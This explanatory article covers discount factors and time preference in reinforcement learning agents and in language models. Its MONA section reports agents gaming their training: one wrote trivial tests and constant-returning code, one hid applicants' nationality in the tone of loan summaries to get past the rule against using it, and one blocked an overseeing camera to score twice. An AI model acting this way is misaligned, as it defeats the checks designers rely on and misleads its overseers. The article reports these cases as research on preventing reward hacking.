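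If the discount factors γ used in training were drawn evenly between 0 and 0.99, only about one in eleven would have an effective horizon above ten steps. Sherstan and colleagues therefore drew half of the extra discount factors evenly by γ and half evenly by horizon. They also multiplied each error by 1−γ, because values at long horizons are larger and would otherwise dominate training.

On data from a robot arm, the single network predicted the speed of the shoulder joint more accurately than separate predictors did at three of four discount factors. On Atari games, it was slightly less accurate than separate networks. Even for horizons between those on which the separate networks had trained, averaging the predictions of the two nearest networks gave better results than the single network. The single network's advantage is that it needs fewer parameters.

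Sherstan and colleagues only predicted the rewards of agents that had already finished training. If the network gives a state a value of 3 at γ = 0.5, that is an estimate of the discounted rewards the existing policy will collect from that state over a short horizon. It does not show what an agent trained with γ = 0.5 would do there.

### Choosing a γ for each episode

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) learns a family of policies that differ in γ and in the size of a bonus for exploring, and uses game scores to choose among them. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 games of a standard Atari set.

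A bandit algorithm picks one of the policies at the start of each episode and records the undiscounted score at the end. It favours the policies that have scored best recently while still trying the others. Because the score is undiscounted, the evaluation discount is 1, whatever discount each policy was trained with. According to Vitalab's summary, *Agent57* (2020), the earlier agent Never Give Up picked its policies at random, which may be why it did poorly on easier games.

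Agent57's policies differ in how they explore as well as in γ, so its results don't isolate the effect of γ. A more direct test added the bandit to R2D2, an earlier agent, with a different γ for each policy. This also improved R2D2, according to Sherwin Chen's notes on the paper. With γ = 0.9999, R2D2 could beat the human baseline on Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of a run. However, using 0.9999 throughout training made learning very unstable. With the bandit, the agent can use such a high γ without using it all the time.

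Agent57 also needed a great deal of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 3,094 on the game Alien after one billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. MEME, a later agent, scored 83,683 after one billion frames.

### Mixing critics state by state

Samiei and colleagues combine discount factors within an episode. Their agent keeps a separate table of action values, called a critic, for each γ. A small gating network takes the current state as input and gives the critics weights that sum to 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted average value.

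The gate learns from the undiscounted prediction error of this average. Suppose two equally weighted critics value an action at 4 and 10, so the average is 7. If the reward plus the average value at the next step is 8, the estimate was too low, and the gate shifts weight towards the critic that estimated 10.

Samiei and colleagues ran ten seeds, each with three tasks in sequence and 4,000 episodes per task. The maximum score was 40 in every task. The horizons in the table come from separate runs with a single γ.

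| Task | Rewards | Best single horizon | Seeds with a poor choice by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 or 32 steps | None reported |
| Goal reaching | 40 for the goal, −0.1 for each lava cell | 32 to 512 steps | 2 |
| Four Rooms | 36 for a jackpot that disappears, 0.5 for each of 8 items | 128 steps | 5 |

The agent scored between 36 and 40 in all runs, close to the best single discount factors. In Four Rooms, however, the jackpot alone is worth 36, so a score in that range can mean that the agent missed every other item. It always learned to collect the jackpot but was less consistent with the rest. The gate favoured a good γ on only four seeds in this task and a poor one on five. (The paper's description covers nine of the ten seeds.)

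The agent collected the jackpot even on the seeds with poor choices, including some where an agent using only the favoured γ did not. The mixture may therefore do more than pick a discount factor. But the program also helped it adapt to new tasks by resetting exploration at each switch and using a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for that task.

The gate's training goal may explain some of the poor choices. Once a critic has converged, its undiscounted error at each step is 1−γ times its value for the next state. If that state is ten steps from a single reward of 1, the error is 0.0005 at γ = 0.5, 0.035 at 0.9, 0.009 at 0.99 and 0 at 1. A very short-sighted critic has a small error far from the reward because it values states there at almost zero, not because it chooses good actions. Training γ to reduce prediction errors caused a similar problem in AdaGamma.

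Samiei and colleagues prove that the gate finds the best γ under certain conditions. One condition is that the critic with the best γ also has the smallest undiscounted error. When 1 is among the available discount factors, as in their experiments, a converged critic at γ = 1 has no error, so the condition can hold only if 1 is the best choice, but in the goal-reaching task γ = 1 was one of the worst.

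### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

Samiei and colleagues cite brain studies as part of their motivation. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the prediction error in reinforcement learning. Standard models use one γ for all these neurons.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks and found that the neurons discount future rewards at different rates. An earlier report with the same title (Masset, 2023) found that a neuron's discount factors in the two tasks were correlated, so the rate seems to depend on the cell and not just on the task. In the same issue of *Nature* as the 2025 paper, Margarida Sousa and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons differ in their sensitivity to the timing and size of rewards,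 and that together they form a map of both.

These findings gave algorithm designers little beyond encouragement. Fedus, Romoff and Badia published their methods years earlier, and the recordings do not show how a gate should set its weights. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already modelled an animal as a set of small agents, each with its own γ, that together discount hyperbolically. In Masset and colleagues' study, work on algorithms instead informed the neuroscience. Alexandre Pouget developed a mathematical algorithm, which the Harvard researchers then applied to their recordings, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*.

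### The horizon of a mixture

An agent can learn values over several horizons and still act on a single one. Multi-Rainbow acts on its values for γ = 0.99, TD(Δ) sums its components to get the value at the largest γ, and Agent57 keeps one policy, and so one γ, for a whole episode. But when a gate weights the horizons differently from state to state, no single γ describes the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent has two critics, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99, and the gate gives them weights of 90% and 10% in some state. A reward t steps away then has the weight

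0.9 × 0.5ᵗ + 0.1 × 0.99ᵗ.

This curve falls below one half after two steps, but a reward 20 steps away keeps 8% of its weight. The average γ is 0.549, which on its own would give an effective horizon of about two steps and almost no weight at step 20. Adding up the curve's weights at all delays gives a horizon of 11.8 steps. The figures differ because each describes a different part of the curve. Swapping the weights on the two discount factors raises the sum to 90.2 steps.

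Changing weights can also make the agent reverse its plans. Suppose it starts one step before a fork that offers a reward of 1 at once or 2 after five more steps. At the start, the weights are 10% on γ = 0.5 and 90% on γ = 0.99, so the rewards are worth 0.94 and 1.70 and the agent plans to wait. At the fork, the gate swaps the weights, so the rewards are worth 1 and 0.25 and the agent takes the immediate reward.

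The agent would avoid this reversal if it updated its weights after every step, as Moghimi and colleagues' agent does, but Samiei and colleagues' gate has no such rule. AdaGamma also makes γ depend on the state, but it applies γ inside the Bellman update, so a reward's weight is the product of the discounts along the way. Each step removes the same factor from the weight of every reward still ahead, so the agent's horizon can vary from state to state without changing how it ranks those rewards.

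## Why a trained agent's horizon can differ from its discount factor

An agent's "discount" can mean the γ in the designer's stated objective, the γ in the program's update rule, or the agent's effective time preference, which is how it trades off sooner and later rewards after training, judging by its choices. These can differ. For example, a designer may train at 0.99 but judge policies by total score, or a policy-gradient program may leave out the outer weight γᵗ. Several other parts of training also affect how far ahead the trained agent seems to look.

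### Where γ goes after training

Whether γ still matters at run time depends on the kind of agent. In the bus engine problem, replacing a worn engine is the best choice if γ is above about 0.61.

- A policy network takes in the engine's condition and gives a probability for each action. It contains no γ.
- A Q-learning agent compares stored values, such as 4.31 for replacing a worn engine and 4.08 for keeping it. These are sums of rewards weighted at γ = 0.9. Changing γ in the settings has no effect until the agent learns new values.
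- An agent that plans with a model of the engine calculates the values when it makes a decision. If the designer lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.5, it stops replacing worn engines at once, without any training.

Even the planner's horizon depends on how far it searches as well as on γ. If it searches ten steps ahead and adds no estimate of the rewards that follow, rewards after step ten don't affect its choice at any γ.

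### Time limits

Most programs stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that how a program handles this limit can change the agent's horizon while γ stays the same. In their gridworld, reaching a goal in one corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching a goal in the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and episodes last at most three steps. They trained three Q-learning agents, all with γ = 0.99.

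| How the program treats the limit | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| As a real ending, with no clock for the agent | Walk to the nearest goal, even if there is too little time |
| As a real ending, with the remaining time as an input | Walk to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| As an interruption, after which rewards would have continued | Walk to the goal worth 50 |

Because the agent has no clock, the time limit acts as a random chance that the episode will end. When the agent moves from a cell that is not next to a goal, the episode ends a third of the time, and the program then counts no future value. The next cell's value therefore gets an average weight of ⅔ × 0.99 = 0.66, which gives an effective horizon of about three steps instead of 100.

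An agent that knows how much time is left can learn to exploit the end of an episode. In another of the paper's examples, jumping gives a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap, where it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, because the episode ends before the agent receives any penalty. At γ = 0.99, discounting would reduce the first penalty by only 1%, but the time limit removes it altogether.

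Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. An agent given a clock and trained on 300-step episodes learned to throw the robot forward just before time ran out. This is sensible if the task ends there, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

### Values that reach past the cut-off

If the time limit on episodes is only a convenience for training, the program can bootstrap at the cut-off by adding the estimated value of the last state, discounted for the steps up to that point. The agent can then learn about rewards beyond the end of an episode from other episodes that passed through similar states.

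Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. They also trained agents to push a cube to one target after another, in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off reached far more targets than standard PPO.

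Both tasks are repetitive, which probably helps. A hopping robot is in much the same state at step 100,000 as at step 100. If a task's later stages looked different, the value at the cut-off would be a guess about states the agent had never visited.

### When selection looks further ahead than the agent

Designers often train several agents and keep the best. This selection can favour behaviour that increases later reward, even if each agent's updates use only immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with agents trained at γ = 0.

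The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe. The table shows its reward at each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. Constant defection therefore earns −0.5 per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. An agent that maximised its discounted return would cooperate only if γ were above 0.5, so one trained at γ = 0 should defect.

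Each policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and the agent adjusted it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Agents trained only with REINFORCE almost always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Every T steps, the program ranks the agents by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the learning rates. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations and shorter intervals produced more cooperation, and agents in large populations often cooperated more than they defected.

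An agent that has been cooperating earns 0 on the scored step, while one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so population-based training tends to copy cooperators. To test whether the outer loop's longer horizon could explain the cooperation, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over T steps. Agents then learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

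But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1. The paper illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5, and the program copies it over another agent. On the next step the copy also earns 0.5, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector now earns −0.5. The program replaces the original with the copy, leaving two defectors. One step later both earn −0.5, less than the cooperators, so the program starts to replace them.

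Q-learning agents with γ = 0 could also learn to cooperate without an outer loop, but only from an unusual starting point. The researchers set the previous action to "cooperate" and gave each agent one artificial memory of earning −0.5 by defecting after a defection. With this start, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Without this start, every agent learned to defect.

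The agent cooperated because it misestimated immediate rewards. It chose its highest-valued action most of the time, so it usually repeated its previous action. Many of its defections therefore followed other defections and earned −0.5, while many of its cooperative actions followed cooperation and earned 0. Since the agent could not see its previous action, it could estimate that defecting was no better than cooperating. In the cooperating runs, the estimated values of both actions stayed near −0.07. These agents behaved as if the next step's reward mattered, but their value estimates included only immediate rewards.

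Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by moving agents between copies of the environment after every step, so that the next agent benefited from any cooperation. Cooperation fell close to the level without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% with ten agents and T = 1. With this change, all the Q-learning agents learned to defect.

They also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy. With selection, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection increased these changes only above 60% accuracy. Moving recommenders between copies of the environment did not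 help.

These experiments show that an outer loop can undo the effect of a low γ in very small systems. Ordinary tuning may do something similar, since a designer who trains 50 agents at γ = 0.99 and keeps the one with the highest total score is selecting with an evaluation discount of 1. The strength of this effect in large neural networks is still debatable, because the clearest results come from policies with one parameter. The news simulation used a small network, but its designers built in the effects on users that selection then amplified.

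### Paying early for later success

A designer can also make an agent with γ = 0 take actions that only help later, by rewarding those actions immediately. If a robot earns a point for picking up a key, it picks up the key even though it gives no weight to opening the door later. Because the designer did the looking ahead and the robot didn't, the robot picks up the key even when the door is already open.

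*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to get a high score in a way the designer would not want. At each step, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent optimises as if γ were 0.

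Pitis's result on trading γ against rewards implies that this can still lead to the best long-term policy if the approval equals the discounted value of the next state under that policy. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval comes from an imperfect expert's values, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, suppose an expert never replaces a worn bus engine. At γ = 0.9, the expert's policy is worth 3.45 from low mileage and 2 from high mileage. Replacing a worn engine gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45 = 2.61, compared with 2 for keeping it, so the agent learns to replace it.

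Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same feedback for both.

- Programming: Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A rater checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times and write code that returned a constant. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on independent tests.
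- Loans: The model summarises a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the correct answer, while their finances predict it 70% of the time. With 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.
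- Camera: On a small grid, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. The agent did not learn to do this when it optimised one step at a time with accurate approval. Longer optimisation horizons made blocking more likely, but the agent needed them to complete the task when the approval was very noisy.

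*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the published PPO program for the camera task sets γ to 1 but cuts recorded episodes into short pieces before updating the policy. With one-step pieces, the agent learns to be as short-sighted as it would at γ = 0. Farquhar and colleagues note that such a cut removes all influence from rewards beyond it, whereas a discount only reduces their influence.

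Long-term incentives can return through the approval signal. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, this time to influence the copy.

Keeping outcomes out of the approval also limits performance, because the agent has no incentive to learn good long-term plans that the overseer can't recognise. In the paper's example, MONA would be unlikely to learn a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answer to each test. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

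The paper proves that MONA's objective gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, but this does not rule out a trained agent that plans ahead. A harmful long-term strategy may begin with a step that happens to earn a high immediate reward. Training on single steps can also produce behaviour organised over many steps, as when language models trained to predict one token at a time write coherent paragraphs.

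Heath also tested approval from a trained classifier instead of exact approval. In the original project's PPO data, the camera-blocking rate under ordinary training was 91.5%. With MONA and exact approval, the agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The best agent with a trained classifier did not block the camera either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It may have been too poorly trained either to block the camera or to behave as intended, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

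### Delays that never came up in training

Suppose every training episode offers a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after at most ten steps. At γ = 0.99, waiting is always better, since a reward of 2 delayed by ten steps is still worth 1.81. The table shows three rules an agent might learn and the choice each would lead to at longer delays.

| Rule | 2 after 10 steps | 2 after 50 steps | 2 after 100 steps |
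|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the rewards at γ = 0.99 | Wait | Wait | Take 1 |
| Always take the larger reward | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Wait for at most ten steps | Wait | Take 1 | Take 1 |

All three rules make the same choice in every training episode and earn the same return, so the training rewards don't determine which one the agent learns. An agent that learns values gets more information from training, because it also fits the discounted value of the larger reward at each delay it encounters. But many curves have the same values at delays of up to ten steps and different values at longer delays.

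This argument shows that the training rewards do not determine the agent's preferences over longer delays, but it does not show which rule an agent will learn. In a table with a separate entry for each delay, the entries for untrained delays keep their initial values. How a neural network extends what it has learned to new delays may depend on its structure, its initial parameters and any earlier training.

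The Hopper experiments are less direct evidence. One agent kept hopping far beyond the length of its training episodes, while another learned a final leap that would have ended in a fall. But the two agents treated the time limit differently, so these results do not show that agents with identical rewards and updates would behave differently at longer delays.

Giving the agent the remaining time as an input adds a further difficulty. Pardo and colleagues scaled this input to run between −1 and 1. If the designer doubles the length of an episode, they can stretch the scale, which makes the input change half as fast, or keep the scale and give the network values outside its training range. In both cases, the γ used in training does not determine how the agent will respond.

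## Measuring the time preference of a trained agent

The discount factor γ does not determine how a trained agent weighs sooner rewards against later ones. To measure this, an experimenter has to offer the agent choices between the two and infer the weighting from what it chooses.

### What a choice reveals

If an exponential discounter prefers a reward of 2 after n steps to a reward of 1 now, 2γⁿ is greater than 1, so γ is above 2^(−1/n). This bound is 0.871 for n = 5, 0.986 for n = 50 and 0.9986 for n = 500. An agent that waits 50 steps but not 500 therefore has a γ between 0.986 and 0.9986. The experimenter can narrow this range by testing delays in between until they find the one at which the agent is indifferent.

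The psychologist James Mazur described a way to find indifference points with animals in *An adjusting procedure for studying delayed reinforcement* (1987). A pigeon repeatedly chooses between a small reward after a fixed delay and a larger reward after an adjustable one. If it keeps choosing the larger reward, the experimenter lengthens the adjustable delay, and if it keeps choosing the smaller one, the experimenter shortens it. The adjustable delay eventually settles near the point where the pigeon is indifferent between the two rewards. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with a different fixed delay.

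Several fixed delays are necessary because a single indifference point fits both an exponential and a hyperbolic curve. Suppose the pigeon is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten seconds. This fits an exponential curve with γ = 0.933 per second and a hyperbolic one with k = 0.1.

| Delay of the smaller reward | Matching delay of the larger, exponential | Matching delay of the larger, hyperbolic |
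|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 |

For an exponential discounter, each extra second before the small reward adds one second to the matching delay. For a hyperbolic discounter, the number of seconds added equals the ratio of the large reward to the small one, which is two here. In Mazur's experiments with pigeons, each extra second added more than one second to the matching delay, which is part of the evidence that animals discount hyperbolically.

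Animals also learn during the experiment, which can distort the result. *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments* (2013) addresses this kind of bias. With a trained network, an experimenter can freeze the parameters and return the agent to the same state before each choice.

### Other causes of apparent impatience

An agent with γ = 0.99 that has learned to expect a 1% chance of termination at each step values a reward n steps away at 0.99ⁿ × 0.99ⁿ = 0.9801ⁿ. Its choices look like those of an agent with γ = 0.9801 and no risk of termination, whose effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

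Errors about the size of rewards can have a similar effect. If an agent with γ = 0.99 has learned to value the reward of 2 at only 1.5, it stops choosing the later reward when the delay exceeds about 40 steps, instead of 69. An experimenter who assumes that it values the reward correctly will infer a γ of 0.983. If the agent underrates all the later rewards by the same proportion, the experimenter can correct for this by measuring how large the later reward must be for the agent to choose it at two different delays. The reward would have to be 1.47 after 10 steps and 2.20 after 50. The ratio of these amounts gives the right γ, because the error cancels.

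The correction fails if the error grows with the reward. Suppose the agent values a reward of m at √m. It is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and m after n steps when √m × 0.99ⁿ = 1, so m must grow by a factor of 1/0.9801 for each step of delay. The agent again appears to have γ = 0.9801, and testing more delays does not help. The experimenter needs a separate measurement of how the agent values rewards of different sizes, for example from choices between gambles with no delay.

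The timing of the trials matters too. Suppose the small reward takes one step, the large one takes six, and a new choice follows immediately. In a session of 60 steps, always taking the small reward earns 60 and always taking the large one earns 20, so an agent with no time preference should take the small reward every time. Adding a pause after the small reward, so that both kinds of trial last equally long, removes this incentive.

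### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goals, usually as a reward function, from its behaviour. Most of its algorithms assume that the agent discounts exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines how much an observer can learn without that assumption.

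In their example, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise for −16, and then enjoy the benefits for 30. The person can instead go home at either of the first two steps for a reward of 0. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the plan to buy the membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

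What such a person does depends on how they handle the conflict:

- A resolute agent sticks to the original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent buys the membership without foreseeing its change of mind, then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts that it would not exercise, so it never buys the membership.

The same rewards and discount function thus produce three different behaviours, two of which an observer can mistake for exponential discounting. With these rewards, an exponential discounter exercises if γ is above about 0.59 and otherwise stays at home, so the resolute agent looks like a patient exponential discounter and the sophisticated agent looks like an impatient one. Only the naïve agent behaves in a way that no optimal exponential discounter would.

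Skalse and Abate then suppose that the observer knows the discount function and how the agent handles such conflicts, and has unlimited data on an agent that is more likely to choose better actions. Even then, many reward functions fit the data. Suppose entering a room earns 0, every action inside it earns 10, and the agent gives the next step's reward a weight of ½. Entering is then worth 5, and the agent would behave in exactly the same way if entering earned 5 and every action inside earned 0.

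The difference appears when the observer uses the inferred rewards with another discount. At γ = 0.9, entering is worth 9 under the first set of rewards and 5 under the second, so an alternative worth 7 is better than entering only under the second set. Skalse and Abate prove that, in episodic tasks with finitely many states, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy under the other discount, unless the two discount functions give the next step the same relative weight. An observer who infers rewards from people who discount hyperbolically therefore cannot rely on those rewards to work out what the people would do if their preferences were consistent over time.

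Pitis showed that a designer can change γ and preserve the optimal policy by also changing the rewards. An observer who knows neither γ nor the rewards therefore cannot recover γ from that policy alone. Delay-choice tests avoid this problem by fixing the rewards in advance.

Schultheis and colleagues also assume that the rewards are known when they infer a discount function from longer sequences of decisions. They record when an agent switches from one action to another, such as from spending its income to investing it. An optimal agent must value the two actions equally at the moment it switches. They therefore search for the discount parameters that minimize the squared difference between the two values, summed over all observed switches. They have to solve for the agent's values again for each candidate set of parameters, and they use a second neural network to estimate how those values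 change with the parameters.

They tested it on simulated investors and on agents moving along a line, adding random noise to the switching times. The mismatch was smallest near the true parameters, and the calculated direction of improvement mostly pointed towards them. The simulated agents were optimal and discounted in the assumed form, so this test checks that the method can recover parameters when its assumptions hold. The method would give wrong estimates for someone like the naïve gym member, because it assumes the agent measures delay from the start of the episode.

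### Tests on reinforcement learning agents

Published delay-choice tests on trained deep reinforcement learning agents seem rare. Fedus and colleagues' Pathworld offers rewards at different delays, but its main results compare the agents' estimated values with the correct ones. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simulated agent a choice between an immediate drug reward followed by a punishment and a better natural reward one step later. When the lower levels of its decision hierarchy are in control, the agent always takes the drug. The experiment models addiction and was not designed to measure an unknown discount.

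The closest experiment uses a task from the study of animal behaviour. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and Mathewson (2022) trained agents to gather food from patches that run down as they feed. The agent must decide when to leave a patch and travel to a fresh one, giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The agents learned to adapt as animals do, and their behaviour came close to optimal once the researchers accounted for discounting. A forager with a lower γ should stay longer in a depleted patch because travel delays the next meal, so it would seem to leave too late if judged by total food alone.

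A direct test would offer a frozen agent familiar rewards at delays inside and outside its training range. This would distinguish an agent that compares discounted values from one that has only learned to wait up to ten steps. The test is hard to set up for an agent trained on only one game, because the agent must recognise the size and delay of each reward. Further training on the test choices could teach the agent the preference the experimenter wants to measure.

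### Asking language models about money

Language models are easier to test because an experimenter can describe the rewards and delays in words. *CogBench* (2024) included an early test of this kind. The test asked each model 10 to 13 questions and ran only once per model, so it cannot show whether the answers are stable.

Mazeika and colleagues measured full discount curves in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 at 12 months, for example, the discount weight for that delay is 0.5. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's curve closely, while an exponential fitted it poorly. Hyperbolic fits improved as models got larger.

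They infer from this that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future, but a hyperbolic discount curve does not by itself imply this. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a reward 60 months away a weight of 1.6%, while an exponential curve with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 55%. The main analysis also excludes models whose answers did not produce consistent curves, so it does not measure how common consistent discounting is.

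*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found less orderly time preferences. It asked models to choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum of about $25, $55 or $85 later. A model with ordinary time preferences should choose the later sum more often as the premium for waiting grows and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

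In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money later. The table shows the fitted discount rate k per day and the delay at which a reward loses half its value (1/k).

| Respondent | k | Days to lose half the value |
|---|---|---|
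| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 40 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 |

On this evidence, the models are several times more patient than people. But the researchers then tested the two Qwen models, small open models from Alibaba, with a search like Mazur's. They kept each immediate sum and delay from the questionnaire and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's choice changed.

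| Model | Questions with a flip | Median k where the answer flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |

By this measure, the same models are less patient than the human controls. Qwen3-4B's median k is about seven times its questionnaire value, and for many questions the search found no flip. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. Its explanation for rejecting $85 in a week mentioned inflation.

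The written reasoning sometimes contradicted the answer. In one example, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. In another, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 today whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but chose the $47 only when the later sum was $924. Both examples came from runs in which the researchers had told the model to answer as a heroin user.

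### Changing the wording

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. They varied the order of the options, the labels and the description of the situation. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year option when the prompt gave no deadline.

| Model | Six-month option listed first | Ten-year option listed first |
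|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

The first three models have a fairly stable preference for the larger sum, while the last two mostly choose whichever option comes second. Averaging over both orders, as *Utility Engineering* does when it estimates preferences, would give Haiku a 62% preference for waiting and hide the effect of option order. Even the stable answers barely constrain the discount rate, because choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months requires only a γ above about 0.84 per year. A moderately patient model and an extremely patient one would both choose the larger sum.

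When the prompt said that only results within one, two or five years mattered, only the six-month option could pay in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and it nearly always picked the option listed first. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models simply switch to the later option when the deadline reaches ten years. A model that reasoned correctly could do the same, since the larger sum arrives in time from then on. The smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options again at deadlines of 20 to 50 years, which is better evidence for a shallow rule.

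Instructions can also change the answers. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices and asked at which one they would first prefer a later payment of about 20 cents. The list could measure only discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. Telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented moved DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini across most of this range. The other ten responded much less, and some, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini also became more patient in the role of finance minister and less patient in a disaster scenario. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference to any of the 12.

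Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, which would look like perfect stability in a test with fixed instructions. For the two responsive models, one sentence in the prompt affected the measured discount factor more than most differences between models did, so a published figure applies only to the model with that prompt.

### Preference or imitation

A language model that answers these questions does not receive the money or wait for it. Its training texts describe many people who prefer money now and include economists' explanations of why. The model could produce a hyperbolic curve by predicting what a person would say, without discounting in its own decisions. Some of the reasons models gave fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B gave "immediate needs" as a reason to take money today, although it has no such needs. Qwen3-8B, answering as a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same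 $54 it could have had immediately, and described waiting as good for impulse control.

Some evidence suggests that models' stated preferences carry over to other answers. *Utility Engineering* asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest in pairwise comparisons. However, these questions were not about delay, and the answers were still statements rather than actions.

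Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the activity of one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The same kind of intervention shifted the model's open-ended writing from urgent problems towards long-term strategy. The model therefore has internal features that affect how it writes about time in more than one format. This makes it less likely that its answers are isolated reactions to a questionnaire, but a model that imitates people would need such features too.

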